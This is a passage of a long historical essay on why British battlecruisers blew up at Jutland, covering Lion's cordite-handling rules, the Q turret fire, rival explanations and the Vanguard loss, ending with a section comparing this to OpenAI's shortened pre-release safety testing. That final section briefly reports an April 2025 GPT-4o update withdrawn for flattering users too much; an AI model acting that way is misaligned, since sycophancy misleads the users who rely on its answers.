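But the memoir doesn't give the times, the number of runs or the guns' rate of fire. Grant also trained the crews before he timed them, so some of their speed may have come from practice. Another ship's crew, given the rules without the training, might have been slower. A drill also doesn't reproduce an hour of lifting 70 lb bags in battle, with smoke, failing lights and wounded men. The turret officers could fairly have replied that a reserve of charges is for when something goes wrong, which a successful drill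 doesn't test.

Jutland was a rougher test of Grant's rules. Soon after Lion opened fire, he visited the magazines of the two forward turrets, A and B, and found one door open and no more than one charge in the handing room. Lion was firing one gun from each turret in turn, so demand was well below the maximum, and Grant was checking rules he had written himself. Even so, he found his crews keeping up with the guns in a real battle.

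### The hit on Q turret

Lion opened fire just after 3.47 p.m. Jutland Crew Lists' *Narrative*, a transcript of an official account, records the first hit on her at 3.51 and the loss of Q turret's roof at 4 p.m. The shell, from the German battlecruiser Lützow, struck where the 9-inch front of the turret met the 3.5-inch roof, carried a piece of armour in with it and burst about three feet inside, over the left gun. It killed or wounded the men in the gunhouse. According to Grove, the burst does not seem to have lit any cordite. The loading cages were too far away, and there were no spare charges in the gunhouse.

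Harvey was badly burned and dying. He called down the voice pipe to the handing room to close the magazine doors and flood the magazine, and sent his sergeant, who was also wounded, to report to the captain, Chatfield. Chatfield had seen the hit and also ordered the flooding, but Harvey had already given the order.

When Grant arrived from the forward turrets, he found the magazine door shut and the handing room crew standing about in silence. "They all seemed stupefied," he wrote. The sergeant told him that the major had ordered the magazine flooded and that the valves had been open for some time. Men from the working chamber were climbing down the trunk, and Grant sent them up to the compartment above because the handing room was overcrowded. He thought of climbing up into the turret, but went to check on X turret, at the stern, instead.

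Grant was uneasy about Q turret and soon came back. He had one foot on the ladder when there was a roar, followed by flame and thick smoke. The fire left smouldering in the turret had reached the charges between the gunhouse and the magazine. If this had happened a few seconds later, he would have been further down the ladder, among the men who burned to death. By his count, the fire killed more than sixty.

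Sources disagree about when this happened. Devon Heritage dates a photograph of the flame to about 4.08 p.m. Grant thought it came 20 or 30 minutes after the hit, and an official account also gives half an hour. Chatfield believed that a draught fanned the fire when the battlecruisers turned north, which Grove places shortly after 4.40. A delay of about half an hour seems most likely.

The delay matters in judging what saved the ship, because Grant's rules allowed one magazine door to stand open during steady firing. If the shell had lit the charges at once, the flash could have reached the handing room before anyone closed that door. Because the fire smouldered first, the crew had time to shut the door and flood the magazine. Having one door to close instead of four made this easier, and Grant thought that under the old system men hurrying to shut all four would have forgotten the cartridges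 lying outside.

The half hour was also a missed chance to clear the turret, which was out of action. Its magazine was flooded, but the charges stayed in the cages and hoppers. Grant's rules did not require anyone to clear a disabled turret or check it for fire, and he regretted for the rest of his life that he had not gone up to look. His sixth rule made sense after the crew's mistaken flooding at Dogger Bank, but it carried a risk too, because flooding now depended on an order from a responsible officer. The one in Q turret lived just long enough to give it.

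### Eight charges, or as many as forty

Grove cites the historian John Campbell, who counted eight exposed charges, or 32 cartridges, from contemporary gunnery records. A 13.5-inch turret held that many when every position on the supply route was full, so no extra cordite was lying about. The total was nine if another charge slid out of the left gun's open breech, as Lion's gunnery officer believed.

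Grant's rules had removed the surplus that other crews added, but none of those eight charges. Nicholas Lambert estimates that surplus in *"Our Bloody Ships" or "Our Bloody System"?* (1998). He points out that other British ships commonly kept 12 charges ready in a turret, and that Indefatigable had extra cordite lockers in her working chambers. He thinks that, with more charges in the handing room, 25, 30 or even 40 could easily have been exposed to flash.

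Lambert puts the weight of 25 charges at just under three tons, which is consistent with charges for the 12-inch guns of Indefatigable and Invincible. The table uses 258 lb for a 12-inch charge and 293 lb for one of Queen Mary's 13.5-inch charges.

| Turret | Exposed charges | Cordite, lb | Cordite, long tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion, Q turret (recorded) | 8 | 2,344 | 1.0 |
| 12-inch turret, Lambert's low figure | 25 | 6,450 | 2.9 |
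| 12-inch turret, Lambert's high figure | 40 | 10,320 | 4.6 |
| 13.5-inch turret, Lambert's low figure | 25 | 7,325 | 3.3 |
| 13.5-inch turret, Lambert's high figure | 40 | 11,720 | 5.2 |

Another ship might therefore have had three to five times as much cordite exposed as Lion. The effect could have increased by more than that ratio, because cordite burns faster as pressure rises. Even the roughly one ton in Lion bent the magazine's bulkheads into saucer shapes, although the turret roof was open and a hatch in the compartment above let gas escape. Grant doubted that the ship would have survived if that hatch had been closed or if there had been more charges in the handing room.

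Campbell's figure of eight charges is firmer than Lambert's range, because it comes from records, while the range is an inference about ships that sank with almost everyone who could have counted the charges. The fire in Seydlitz also suggests that the number of charges alone does not determine whether a ship survives. It burned 62 charges in two turrets, or about 31 in each, which is well within Lambert's range, and the ship survived. Seydlitz used a different propellant, and its main charges had brass cases. Loose charges probably made a British turret fire much more dangerous, but the nature of the cordite also mattered.

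### How far to trust the memoir

Grant finished his memoir at the beginning of 1947, more than thirty years after the battle, when he was nearly 75. No publisher accepted it. The historian Arthur Marder used it in the 1960s, but it was then forgotten until copies reached two museums in the 1990s. Grove checked it against naval records and found small errors, such as the wrong officer in a story about a promotion on New Year's Eve 1915. He also adjusted the wording of two rules. In the typescript, the first rule has a single magazine "in use only during action", but Grove thinks the "only" is misplaced.

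Grant was ashore during Dogger Bank, so his account of the open cases there comes from men who had been present, and he makes clear that he imagined part of the scene ("I can picture the crews"). He also had a reason to remember the old practice as bad, because that made his reforms look better. Vice-Admiral Geoffrey Blake, who had been on Jellicoe's staff at Jutland, didn't believe the story when Marder published it. Blake had seen Grant soon after the battle and was sure that Grant would have mentioned the new drill.

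On the other hand, Grant doesn't generally inflate his own part. The clearest example is the order to flood the magazine, which he credited to Harvey. Harvey posthumously received the Victoria Cross, Britain's highest award for gallantry, for giving that order. In *CPO ?*, a Great War Forum thread, a contributor replying to Old Tom quotes a different account from the fleet's gunnery orders of May 1918. In that account, the Chief Gunner reached the magazine two or three minutes after the hit and learned what had happened. Someone then ordered the door closed and, later, the magazine flooded. The wording doesn't identify who, but the contributor takes it to credit Grant, and Grant's family had a tradition that he gave the order.

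Private Harry Willows, who was in the handing room, supports him about the door. The same contributor summarises Willows as saying that Harvey ordered it shut and that Willows shut it before Grant appeared. Willows's evidence is also much earlier than the memoir. The National Maritime Museum's *Papers containing accounts of experiences and observations on the Battle of Jutland* lists his reminiscences in a file of Beatty's dated June to August 1916. Harvey therefore very probably gave the order about the door. Who ordered the flooding is less certain, because Harvey, Chatfield and Grant could each have done so within a few minutes. According to the 1918 orders, the closed door had probably saved the ship, so this uncertainty matters less than it might seem from the argument over the medal.

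A stronger objection to the memoir is that Admiralty officials later cited Lion as an example of poor handling, which would be surprising if the ship had the best rules in the fleet. They may have been thinking of Lion's earlier practice, or of Q turret itself, where every cage and waiting position held a charge covered only in silk. That was poor handling by the standards the Navy adopted after the battle, even if it was better than what other ships did.

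The memoir is most reliable on what Grant saw and did himself. Campbell's count independently supports it by showing a turret in action with no cordite piled up. The count doesn't prove that the crew had piled up cordite before Grant came, or that the other battlecruisers were still doing so in May 1916. The memoir is useful testimony for those claims, but it needs support from other sources.

### Why the rules stayed in one ship

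Chatfield had seen the trial and approved the rules, but he commanded only Lion. Each battlecruiser managed its own gunnery, and Chatfield was not the senior captain in the force. To change practice in the other ships, he had to persuade Beatty to give an order. Nobody knows whether he tried. Grove blames weak staff work and thinks Chatfield later had reason to avoid the subject. In his memoirs, Chatfield attributed Lion's survival to a "charmed life" and never mentioned Grant.

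It would also have been hard to persuade others to adopt the idea. Beatty wanted faster fire, and all the turret officers in his flagship had expected the rules to cause delay until they saw the test. Another captain would have had to take the word of Lion's officers for the result. There had been no open scandal to make him listen either, because Grant and Longhurst had deliberately dealt with the mixed cordite quietly. Grant was also a warrant officer, ranking below the most junior commissioned officer in the fleet.

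Grant had informal chances to tell other ships about his work. Once a month Lion's warrant officers held a party for their counterparts from three other ships, who soon returned the invitation. On 29 May 1916, Grant went to a farewell party aboard Queen Mary, which blew up two days later. He doesn't mention discussing cordite at these gatherings. After Jutland, the Admiralty sent a circular to all its admirals calling for much tighter handling of ammunition.

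## Indefatigable, Queen Mary and Invincible: the rival explanations

Lion survived her turret fire, so officers could inspect her bulkheads and question her crew. Naval Gazing counts only 17 survivors among the 3,326 men aboard the three battlecruisers that blew up, so historians have had to rely on what men in other ships saw from a distance, on the damage to ships that stayed afloat and, more recently, on the wrecks.

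### The three sinkings

Indefatigable, the last of the six ships in Beatty's line, blew up first. Just after Lion lost the roof of Q turret, at about 4 p.m., three shells fell together on Indefatigable and appeared to hit the outer edge of her upper deck, level with the after turret. An explosion followed, and she dropped out of the line, sinking by the stern. Another salvo hit her near A turret, towards the bow, and she turned over and disappeared. This account comes from Beatty's despatch of 12 June 1916, in Battle of Jutland Crew Lists' *Letter from Vice-Admiral Commanding Battle Cruiser Fleet*. Beatty was at the other end of the line in a damaged ship, so he was probably relying on other people's reports.

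If he is right about the deck edge, the loss of Indefatigable is the hardest of the three to explain by a turret fire. A shell that struck beside the turret might have burst against the barbette and lit the charges in the working chamber, as happened in Seydlitz. It might also have gone deeper into the ship, and nobody who could have settled the question survived.

Queen Mary blew up at 4.26 p.m., 38 minutes into the action, under fire from Derfflinger and Seydlitz, and sank with 1,266 men. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Loss of HMS 'Queen Mary' at the Battle of Jutland* gives the common view that two shells from Derfflinger hit her forward and that her forward magazines exploded. The bow broke away at the foremast. The stern listed and rose, and another explosion destroyed it. History of War's *Queen Mary* describes three hits from Derfflinger. Two struck Q turret and did limited damage, and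 the third struck near A and B turrets, whose magazines both blew up. Both accounts place the fatal damage forward, but neither establishes whether the last shell hit a turret or the hull beside one. If two shells did hit Q turret, a turret hit did not always destroy the ship.

Invincible was fighting elsewhere, as the flagship of Rear-Admiral Horace Hood, whose three battlecruisers Jellicoe had sent ahead to join Beatty. At first the mist was to her advantage, and she hit the German flagship Lützow eight times in eight minutes. Hood called to his gunnery officer, "Keep at it as quickly as you can." Then the mist parted, and the German gunners could see her clearly. At about 6.30 p.m. a salvo hit Q turret, amidships, above a magazine that held 400 shells and 50 tons of cordite, according to Gideon Haigh's account for the Naval Historical Society of Australia. The cordite figure is roughly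 consistent with the number of shells, since 400 charges of 258 lb weigh 46 tons.

Bryan Gasson, a marine in a separate compartment at the back of that turret, was the only man inside it to survive. McCartney (2014), in *Loss and Survival at Sea*, quotes his recollection that a shell struck between the two guns and seemed to lift off the turret's roof, and that "the flashes passed down to both midship magazines". He can't have seen the magazines from there, so he must have inferred the last part afterwards. But no other known witness was as close to a fatal hit. A photograph of the moment also shows the main explosion amidships, with a jet of flame coming from under the fore turret. The evidence for a turret fire is therefore good for Invincible, fair for Queen Mary and poor for Indefatigable.

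### Could a shell have reached the magazines?

For most of the twentieth century, writers blamed the loss of the three battlecruisers on weak armour. Lambert opens his 1998 article by observing that this weakness was about the only point on which nearly all authorities agreed. In the standard account, a German shell went through the thin deck or side and burst in or beside a magazine.

Damage to the surviving ships makes this unlikely. Naval Gazing reports that German shells burst within 16 to 24 feet of the first part of the ship they struck. They were falling at about 20 degrees to the horizontal at the time, so the depth a shell reached was

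depth = distance travelled × sin 20°

This gives a depth of 5.5 feet for a shell that travelled 16 feet and 8.2 feet for one that travelled 24. Even at 30 degrees, the second shell would have descended only 12 feet, and the main magazines lay several decks down. The calculation makes a burst inside a magazine look exceptional, but it doesn't rule out every route, because a shell that entered through the side would have started lower than one that came through the upper deck.

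Looking only at survivors could mislead, because any ship with a deep hit in a magazine would have sunk. Naval Gazing answers that magazines filled only a minority of a battlecruiser's volume. If German shells had often gone deep, some should have burst among the boilers and engines of ships that got home, and none did. If, for illustration, a quarter of deep hits would strike a magazine, the chance that the only three deep hits all did so would be one in 64. If the share was half, the chance would be one in eight.

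There was one partial exception. Fragments of a 12-inch shell that hit the battleship Barham tore a 12-by-15-inch hole in the inch-thick steel deck above a magazine for her 6-inch guns, but the cordite below did not catch fire. So German fire could reach a magazine, at least with splinters. This is the only recorded case, so it can't show that splinters were harmless, and a whole shell bursting there would have been much worse.

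Thin armour could still have contributed by letting shells into the turrets. The shell that nearly destroyed Lion got in where the front of Q turret met its roof, and stronger plates might have kept it out. National Records of Scotland's *Battle of Jutland 1916* lists weaker armour as a contributing cause alongside poor flash protection and the handling of ammunition. That seems fair if it means the armour around the guns. But shells got into turrets on both sides at Jutland and the German battlecruisers did not blow up, so what happened to the fire after a hit mattered more than the armour.

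The German ships also had more chances to start such fires. Brooks counts at least 22 German hits against six British ones in the first phase of the battle, and at least 13 more German hits in the second, when the British battlecruisers scored about three. He thinks Indefatigable and Queen Mary would most probably have survived if Beatty had brought all ten of his heavy ships into action together, instead of leaving four fast battleships behind. Beatty's tactics help explain why German gunners had so many chances to cause a magazine explosion, though not why a magazine would explode.

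### Lambert's case against the crews

Lambert focused on the crews' practices rather than the ships. According to the summary in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, he concluded that the cause was the practice of stacking cordite bags in the turret to increase the rate of fire. Lambert also argued that crews left flash doors open to load faster. On this view, a shell that hit the turret only had to ignite the first charge, because fire could then spread along the exposed cordite to the rest.

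The idea fits the way the three ships sank, since each blew up suddenly without having taken heavy punishment. It also fits the Navy's 1916 report on Indefatigable, which described a "direct train of Cordite", and Grant's discovery that Lion's crew had worked at Dogger Bank with open cases and piles of charges. If Lion, the flagship, had needed a new chief gunner to stop this, ships without such a gunner may well have continued the practice.

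The case is weaker on detail. Naval Gazing, which accepts most of it, acknowledges that historians disagree about what the crews did with the cordite cases. Norman Friedman thinks charges normally travelled to the guns in their cases, so crews who discarded the cases early would have been clearing clutter. John Roberts suggests that the cases were fixed to racks in the magazine, and that the fault lay in opening them early and storing cartridges bare. D. K. Brown's version is close to Grant's. All three describe something unsafe, but they disagree about the normal procedure, which makes it hard to say who departed from it.

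The 1916 report on Indefatigable is also less critical of the crews than it first appears. According to the National Archives' transcript, the fault lay in "the method adopted in the transportation of charges to the guns". Charges travelled outside fireproof cases along an open route from magazine to gun. The report attributes part of the danger to the number of charges "usually" along that route, but it doesn't accuse anyone of disobeying an order or removing a door. "Usually" could refer to a turret with every cage and tray full, which was how the machinery worked, as easily as to cordite piled up by the crew. Readers who already believe that crews piled up cordite will assume the second meaning.

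Crews are usually said to have given up safeguards to fire faster, but Beatty's battlecruisers made only six hits in the opening phase. Brooks attributes this mainly to inaccurate ranges, smoke and a clumsy approach, none of which a faster supply of cordite could have fixed. Invincible did much better, but she was firing at about 9,000 yards, half the range at which Beatty's ships had opened fire, and in mist that for a time hid her from her target. Hood's message shows that he wanted rapid fire at that moment, but not how his crew had stored their charges.

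### Harley's reply

The naval historian Simon Harley disputes Lambert's account of crews who discarded their protection. He points out that the rules did not require magazine doors to stay shut while ammunition was passing through them. He adds that most of the barriers along the ammunition's route later turned out not to be flashproof, and that few breaches of the rules have been proven.

The point about the doors is hard to rebut, because no crew could have shut a heavy door between one cartridge and the next. Even under Grant's rules, the magazine in use could stay open during steady firing. The Navy supplied its guns through open magazine doors, so an open door at Jutland was not a sign of indiscipline.

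If Harley's second point is right and a flash door could not have stopped the burning gas of several charges, a crew whose door was missing or propped open lost less protection than it seems. Lion is the best evidence for this. Her crew were following Grant's rules, and the flash still got past the doors along the hoist and into the handing room. The closed magazine door held, supported by the floodwater behind it.

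Harley's third point is fair about the evidence but less conclusive, because nearly everyone who could have testified about the handing rooms of the three lost ships was dead. Proof of a breach would be scarce whether or not the crews had broken rules. The point also doesn't refute Grant's testimony. Harley's argument is strongest against the claim that the crews were reckless. It is weaker against the claim that there was too much loose cordite, since a pile of charges could blow up a ship even if no order had forbidden it.

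In January 1916, four months before Jutland, the Grand Fleet ordered that cleaners must not work unsupervised in magazines and that nobody should enter in boots with nails or iron tips, according to Schleihauf. Dust from some magazine floors had turned out to contain cordite or gunpowder and to burn very easily. So Jellicoe's command knew that magazine discipline was poor in places and had begun to tighten it. But these orders dealt with sparks and unsupervised workers in harbour, not with the supply of charges in battle.

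### Were the flash doors removed, left open or inadequate?

The claim that crews removed flash doors is unproven. Naval Gazing says they did, and that the Navy put flashtight doors back soon after the battle, but it cites no order, drawing or witness for the removal. Grant doesn't mention it. Some crews may have taken out some doors, but no evidence supports the popular belief that battlecruisers were systematically stripped of them.

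Magazine doors stood open during firing in Lion, and almost certainly in the other ships. The evidence is weaker for the smaller doors and flaps along the hoist. Lambert suggests that crews left them open, which is plausible for men in a hurry, but nobody has shown that this happened in Indefatigable, Queen Mary or Invincible.

The best-supported explanation is that the barriers were inadequate even when crews used them properly. The fire in Lion and the Navy's later work on the flash-tight scuttle both support this. M. Chambers, writing in the Daily Express ten years after the battle, drew the same conclusion. The New Zealand Herald (1926) reprinted his complaint that the ships had lacked any device to isolate the magazines from a fire at the guns, and that nobody had been "brought to book". He blamed the Navy's construction department, but gunnery officers shared the responsibility because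 they had worked with the arrangement for years and accepted it.

### What the wrecks show

The nautical archaeologist Innes McCartney, who has surveyed the Jutland wrecks since 2000, tested Lambert's suggestion about open flash doors by examining an ammunition hoist in the armoured cruiser Defence, which blew up in the battle with all 903 men aboard and lies largely intact at 50 metres. *The Armoured Cruiser HMS Defence* reports that the forward turret's exposed hoist still holds two shells that were on their way up to the guns. The hoist had collapsed at exactly the point where the upper doors would have been, so McCartney could draw no conclusion.

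McCartney found open and closed cordite cases near the after turret of Defence. He does not treat the open ones as evidence of careless handling, because the magazine has collapsed over the years and its contents have moved. He describes a similar collapse around a magazine in Queen Mary. Weakened lids would also have blown off in a fire, so one would expect to find open cases after an explosion however the crew had left them.

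A claim about Invincible's guns has also been exaggerated in retelling. Haigh writes, again for the Naval Historical Society of Australia, that divers on the 75th anniversary found her breeches loaded, as if waiting for the order to fire. McCartney more cautiously reports that he saw the breeches in her after turret shut, and took this to mean that the ship was about to fire or had just fired. A shut breech may be loaded or empty, and it does not show how much cordite was in the handing room.

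The wreck surveys have been more useful for checking witnesses' accounts. *Jutland 2016* (McCartney, 2016) reports that the main part of Queen Mary lies upside down and points the opposite way to her course. More than 90,000 sailors were at the battle, and none reported seeing her sink like that. The nearest account came from a petty officer in the foretop of a passing cruiser, who could not make sense of what he saw. *The Opening and Closing Sequences of the Battle of Jutland 1916 Re-examined* (McCartney, 2017) reports that Indefatigable broke in two, seemingly without anyone noticing. Witnesses thought Defence had disintegrated, but most of the ship is still there.

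Many men failed to see a ship break in half, so Beatty's statement that three shells struck the edge of a deck is weak evidence of where they hit. Accounts of the exact order of the hits on Queen Mary are weak evidence for the same reason. Smoke and spray hid a great deal, and the final explosions took seconds.

Better evidence may never be found. German firms salvaged Indefatigable in the 1950s and left her in tiny pieces, according to the Cultural Heritage Agency of the Netherlands, and McCartney estimates that looters have stripped about 60% of the Jutland wrecks on an industrial scale. A flash door still in its frame could settle the question for one turret in one ship, but so far nobody has found one.

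### Cordite and the ships outside Beatty's command

Defence belonged to the Grand Fleet's cruiser screen, not to the battlecruisers, and she was an older ship with smaller guns. Another armoured cruiser, Black Prince, also blew up that night. Beatty's emphasis on rapid fire can't easily explain either loss. Bad habits may have spread through the whole Navy, as Grant believed, but these ships also used the same propellant as the battlecruisers.

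McCartney's reconstruction of the loss of Defence shows how readily cordite burned. The magazine under the forward turret exploded and tore off the bow. Almost at once, flame ran aft along the upper deck and lit the cordite in the other turrets. A captain watching from the battleship Warspite had seen a flicker run along the forecastle and up the fore turret before Defence exploded. Of the eight smaller turrets whose remains McCartney could examine, four had lost their roofs. The other four kept theirs, so the cordite in them probably burned less violently.

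In American tests during the Second World War, a flash that would ignite one unit of the US Navy's propellant would ignite 75 units of cordite, according to Naval Gazing. Cordite contained nitroglycerine, unlike the American propellant. The comparison is only a rough guide to how easily cordite caught fire in 1916, because both recipes had changed by the Second World War and because German propellant, which also contained nitroglycerine, behaved better in ships.

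Cordite can therefore explain why a fire became an explosion, but the handling of charges and the design of the hoists explain how flame reached the magazine. These causes acted in sequence. A shell pierced the armour around a turret, or burst close enough to start a fire. The fire reached charges covered only in silk, perhaps with piles of extra ones below. Weak barriers and an open magazine door let the flash through, and the cordite behind the door exploded. Removing any one of these causes might have saved a ship, which is partly why each explanation has had such confident supporters.

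How much each link mattered probably varied between ships. Schleihauf's list of improvements made after a later disaster contains a small clue about Invincible. The Navy removed "unweakened" cordite cases, whose lids would not give way early to relieve the pressure, from three ships, including Invincible's sisters Indomitable and Inflexible. Invincible very likely had the same cases in 1916, and her crew had no say in that. If she did, a fire in her magazine was more likely to end in an explosion than the same fire in Lion.

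### How armour came to take the blame

Beatty seems to have suspected more than one cause. One of his officers, W. S. Chalmers, remembered him coming into Lion's chart-house after the battle and saying that there was something wrong with the ships and "something wrong with our system." Lambert took his title from this remark. Chalmers doesn't record what Beatty meant by the system. He could have meant signalling or tactics as easily as cordite handling.

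The Navy acted on ammunition handling before it had agreed on a cause. The Admiralty sent out its circular, and the fleet tightened its rules on magazines. Schleihauf prints twelve Grand Fleet orders dated 6 December 1916. Magazines could be opened only on the direct authority of responsible officers, who were personally accountable for the doors and hatches. Men had to wear magazine shoes or special overshoes. Crews were not to load charges with torn igniters into the main cages. The orders end with a warning that familiarity with explosives can breed contempt, which is close to Grant's diagnosis of the year before. None of the twelve limits the number of charges between the magazine and the gun, so the fleet had to rely on other instructions and its new fittings for that.

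Officials in London and commanders at sea disagreed about what had gone wrong. Rear-Admiral Frederick Tudor, the Third Sea Lord, was responsible for the Navy's ships and equipment, and Eustace Tennyson d'Eyncourt was its chief designer. They held that exposed cordite, not inadequate armour, was the main cause of the battlecruisers' destruction. Jellicoe and Beatty pressed for more armour. According to Rasor's summary of Lambert, the investigation ended without agreement.

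Both sides had reputations to protect. If the crews had mishandled cordite, their admirals had allowed it or failed to notice, and the families of more than three thousand dead men might ask why. If the ships were badly protected, more of the blame fell on the designers. That threatened D'Eyncourt less than it might have, because his predecessor had designed all three ships. Jellicoe had more at stake because he had supervised the Navy's shipbuilding from 1908 to 1910, when it was ordering ships of this kind. When he blamed thin armour, he was partly blaming decisions from his own time in office, so self-interest doesn't fully explain his position.

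The commanders also had some honest reasons. They had seen a shell tear open Lion's turret. They might have to fight again within weeks, and crews who had watched three ships vanish needed to believe that someone was making their ship stronger. An extra inch of steel over a magazine was a remedy they could see. The fleet got safer handling as well as the extra armour.

At the end of 1916 Jellicoe became First Sea Lord, the professional head of the Navy and Tudor's superior, and Beatty took over the Grand Fleet. Dockyards fitted extra deck armour to existing ships, and designers added thousands of tons of it to the new battlecruiser Hood. Naval Gazing says thin decks became the official explanation despite the constructors' objections, and that this explanation was one of the few things Beatty and Jellicoe agreed on after the war.

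Beatty was First Sea Lord from 1919 to 1927, while the Navy was preparing its accounts of the battle. Yates (1998), in *The Jutland controversy*, argues that Beatty misled both his contemporaries and later historians by hiding defects in the way he had run the battlecruisers, and that without him there would probably have been no lasting controversy. The thesis shows that Beatty had the position and the will to shape the record, but it is mainly about training, conduct and command, so it doesn't prove that he set out to conceal the truth about cordite.

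The loss of Hood, which blew up under German fire in 1941, is poor evidence about what happened in 1916, though it seemed to confirm the armour theory. Naval Gazing accepts that a shell reached one of her magazines. But she was facing guns and shells a generation newer than those at Jutland, and her armour was broadly comparable to that of British battleships with 15-inch guns.

### Vanguard, July 1917

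The battleship Vanguard, which had thicker armour than the battlecruisers lost at Jutland, blew up at anchor in Scapa Flow on the night of 9 July 1917, thirteen months after the battle. The ship had not fired a gun that day, so neither a German shell nor hurried reloading caused the explosion. A court of inquiry considered four possible causes: cordite that was unstable when the ship received it, cordite that had deteriorated through treatment on board, some unrecognised danger in the ship, and sabotage.

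Sabotage got serious attention because John Harston, a dockyard fitter, had worked in Vanguard until a few hours before the explosion, and in the cruiser Natal just before she blew up in 1915. The court found nothing suspicious in his evidence, and nobody has since. A spy who could reach Vanguard could also have reached newer and more valuable ships nearby.

The inquiry found that magazine practice still varied widely from ship to ship, even after Jutland and the orders of December 1916. In Vanguard, the men who swept the magazines could apparently get the keys themselves. In the battleship Monarch, the keys hung in a locked board, but in a very public place with no sentry. Vegetable peelings had got into two of Collingwood's magazines through the ventilation, and someone in Bellerophon found a half-filled tobacco pipe in an air trunk. When ships searched their cordite after the disaster,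 Thunderer's crew discovered a box of matches between two cartridges.

None of it made a gun fire faster, which supports Grant's view of why standards had slipped. But the demand for more ammunition did affect where cordite was stored. The Navy had raised the number of shells in its battleships from about 80 to 100 per gun, and the main magazines no longer had room for all the propellant, so Vanguard kept some of her 12-inch cordite in magazines meant for her 4-inch guns.

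The court could not name a cause or a culprit. It praised the organisation on board and concluded that either an "avoidable cause" had lit the cordite or some of it had become unstable. Naval Gazing favours decaying cordite. None of Vanguard's stock was more than eight years old, so Schleihauf thinks it more likely that a fire in a neighbouring coal bunker or fuel store heated the steel wall of a magazine until the cordite behind it caught fire. His explanation would also fit later tests, which found that some parts of a magazine in Lion and in the battleship Queen Elizabeth could be hotter than the rest and that the thermometer tubes would never have detected it.

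Divers have since confirmed one part of the court's reconstruction. The Royal Navy's *Divers shed light on wreck* (2017) reports that they found the bow and stern intact and placed the main explosion amidships, around P and Q turrets. That agrees with what witnesses said in 1917, so observers of a single ship at anchor gave more accurate accounts than those in the smoke of Jutland.

The Navy was already replacing its older cordite when Vanguard blew up. It withdrew about 6,000 tons between April and June 1917 and made the new stock from cleaner cotton with longer acid treatment. As many as 249 of Vanguard's cases may have been due for replacement. After the inquiry, the Navy introduced common routines for checking temperatures, better locks, a magazine log, and sprinkler-like drenching systems that the dockyards installed as ships came in for refit. Revised regulations followed in March 1918.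 The changes took years to reach every ship, and in 1920 engineers were still looking for a satisfactory seal for the cordite case.

### Three different failures

People often describe all of this as crews ignoring the rules, which runs together three kinds of failure that need different remedies.

The simplest kind of failure is breaking a rule. A man knows the standard and departs from it, perhaps to work faster or because nobody has ever been hurt. Grant's account of open cases and blocked passages at Dogger Bank is the best evidence of this in the battlecruisers, if those practices were against orders, as he believed. It is good evidence for Lion in January 1915 but only suggestive for the three ships that blew up sixteen months later. Better supervision can stop this kind of failure, as it did in Lion.

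Crews can also follow an unsafe rule. The magazine door stood open during firing because the approved way of supplying the guns required it, and a fully loaded 13.5-inch turret had eight bare charges in its cages and trays even when everyone did his job correctly. Egidy had made the same complaint about the regulations in Seydlitz. A stricter captain can't fix this, because his men already do what he asks. Someone with authority over the whole fleet has to change the rule, and probably the equipment too.

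Trusting an untested barrier is harder to notice because the protection exists on paper. The Navy had doors and flaps on its hoists, vents in its magazines and a propellant that it thought would burn without exploding. No one had tested these in a large cordite fire in a closed space. An inspector who visited Queen Mary in May 1916 could have counted the charges in the handing room, reported any that should not have been there, and checked that every flash door closed. He would have needed a trial like those the Navy began in the old battleship Vengeance the following year to learn whether a closed door would stop the flash.

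## OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o and later models

The Navy held its flash trials only after the battle, but an AI lab can test a model before releasing it, if it allows enough time. People who worked with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have accused it of allowing too little time, first for GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, and again in April 2025 for later models. Later that April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. Haste explains less of that failure, because OpenAI ran its usual tests and most of the results were good.

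### One week for GPT-4o

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI and other companies promised the White House they would test new models for safety. That October, OpenAI announced a preparedness team to measure catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply the team's framework. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed these evaluations into one week.

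Three people, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, told the Post that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry. Before testing began, the company had invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Employees had complained about the schedule, although they expected the model to pass the tests.

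The most useful evidence comes from a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, who confirmed that the evaluations took one week. He thought this was long enough, but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team had afterwards said, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

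The representative had anticipated the problem. In April he agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

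The plan was sensible, because OpenAI could respond to a bad result by changing what it released instead of cancelling the launch. But testers had to recognise a bad result within the week. The fixed date also left less time for review. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, which studies the risk scores and advises the company's leaders, that it would have limited time to analyse them.

GPT-4o got more than a week of safety testing overall. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, worked on versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. OpenAI launched it on 13 May, so they had about ten weeks before the launch and six after it. But the tests for catastrophic risk had only a single week. The representative described a team ready to start "the moment we have the model", which suggests that the model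 arrived late and the launch date didn't move.

OpenAI knew about the dangers these tests looked for, since it had set up the team to measure them. It is less clear whether competition caused the hurry. The Post's sources blamed a date set by the leadership, and the article mentions accusations that OpenAI put commercial interests first, but nobody in it says that a rival's plans determined the date. Nor did anyone claim that the tests had missed something dangerous. The time OpenAI saved is also hard to estimate, because there was no earlier major launch under the same framework to compare with.

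### From months to days

In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut testing time for its newest models. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told her that staff and outside groups now had days for evaluations that had once taken months, and that the tests had become less thorough. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised the story on 11 April, and the blogger Goldbach (2025) reproduced the article in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*.

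Her sources said testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023. One of those testers said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the work. With o3, a model designed for complex reasoning, they said some testers had less than a week. An o3 tester called the change "reckless" and said that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster."

Several people with direct knowledge of the testing blamed "competitive pressures" from companies such as Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. They were anonymous, and OpenAI did not accept their description, but their account is the clearest evidence that competition was the motive.

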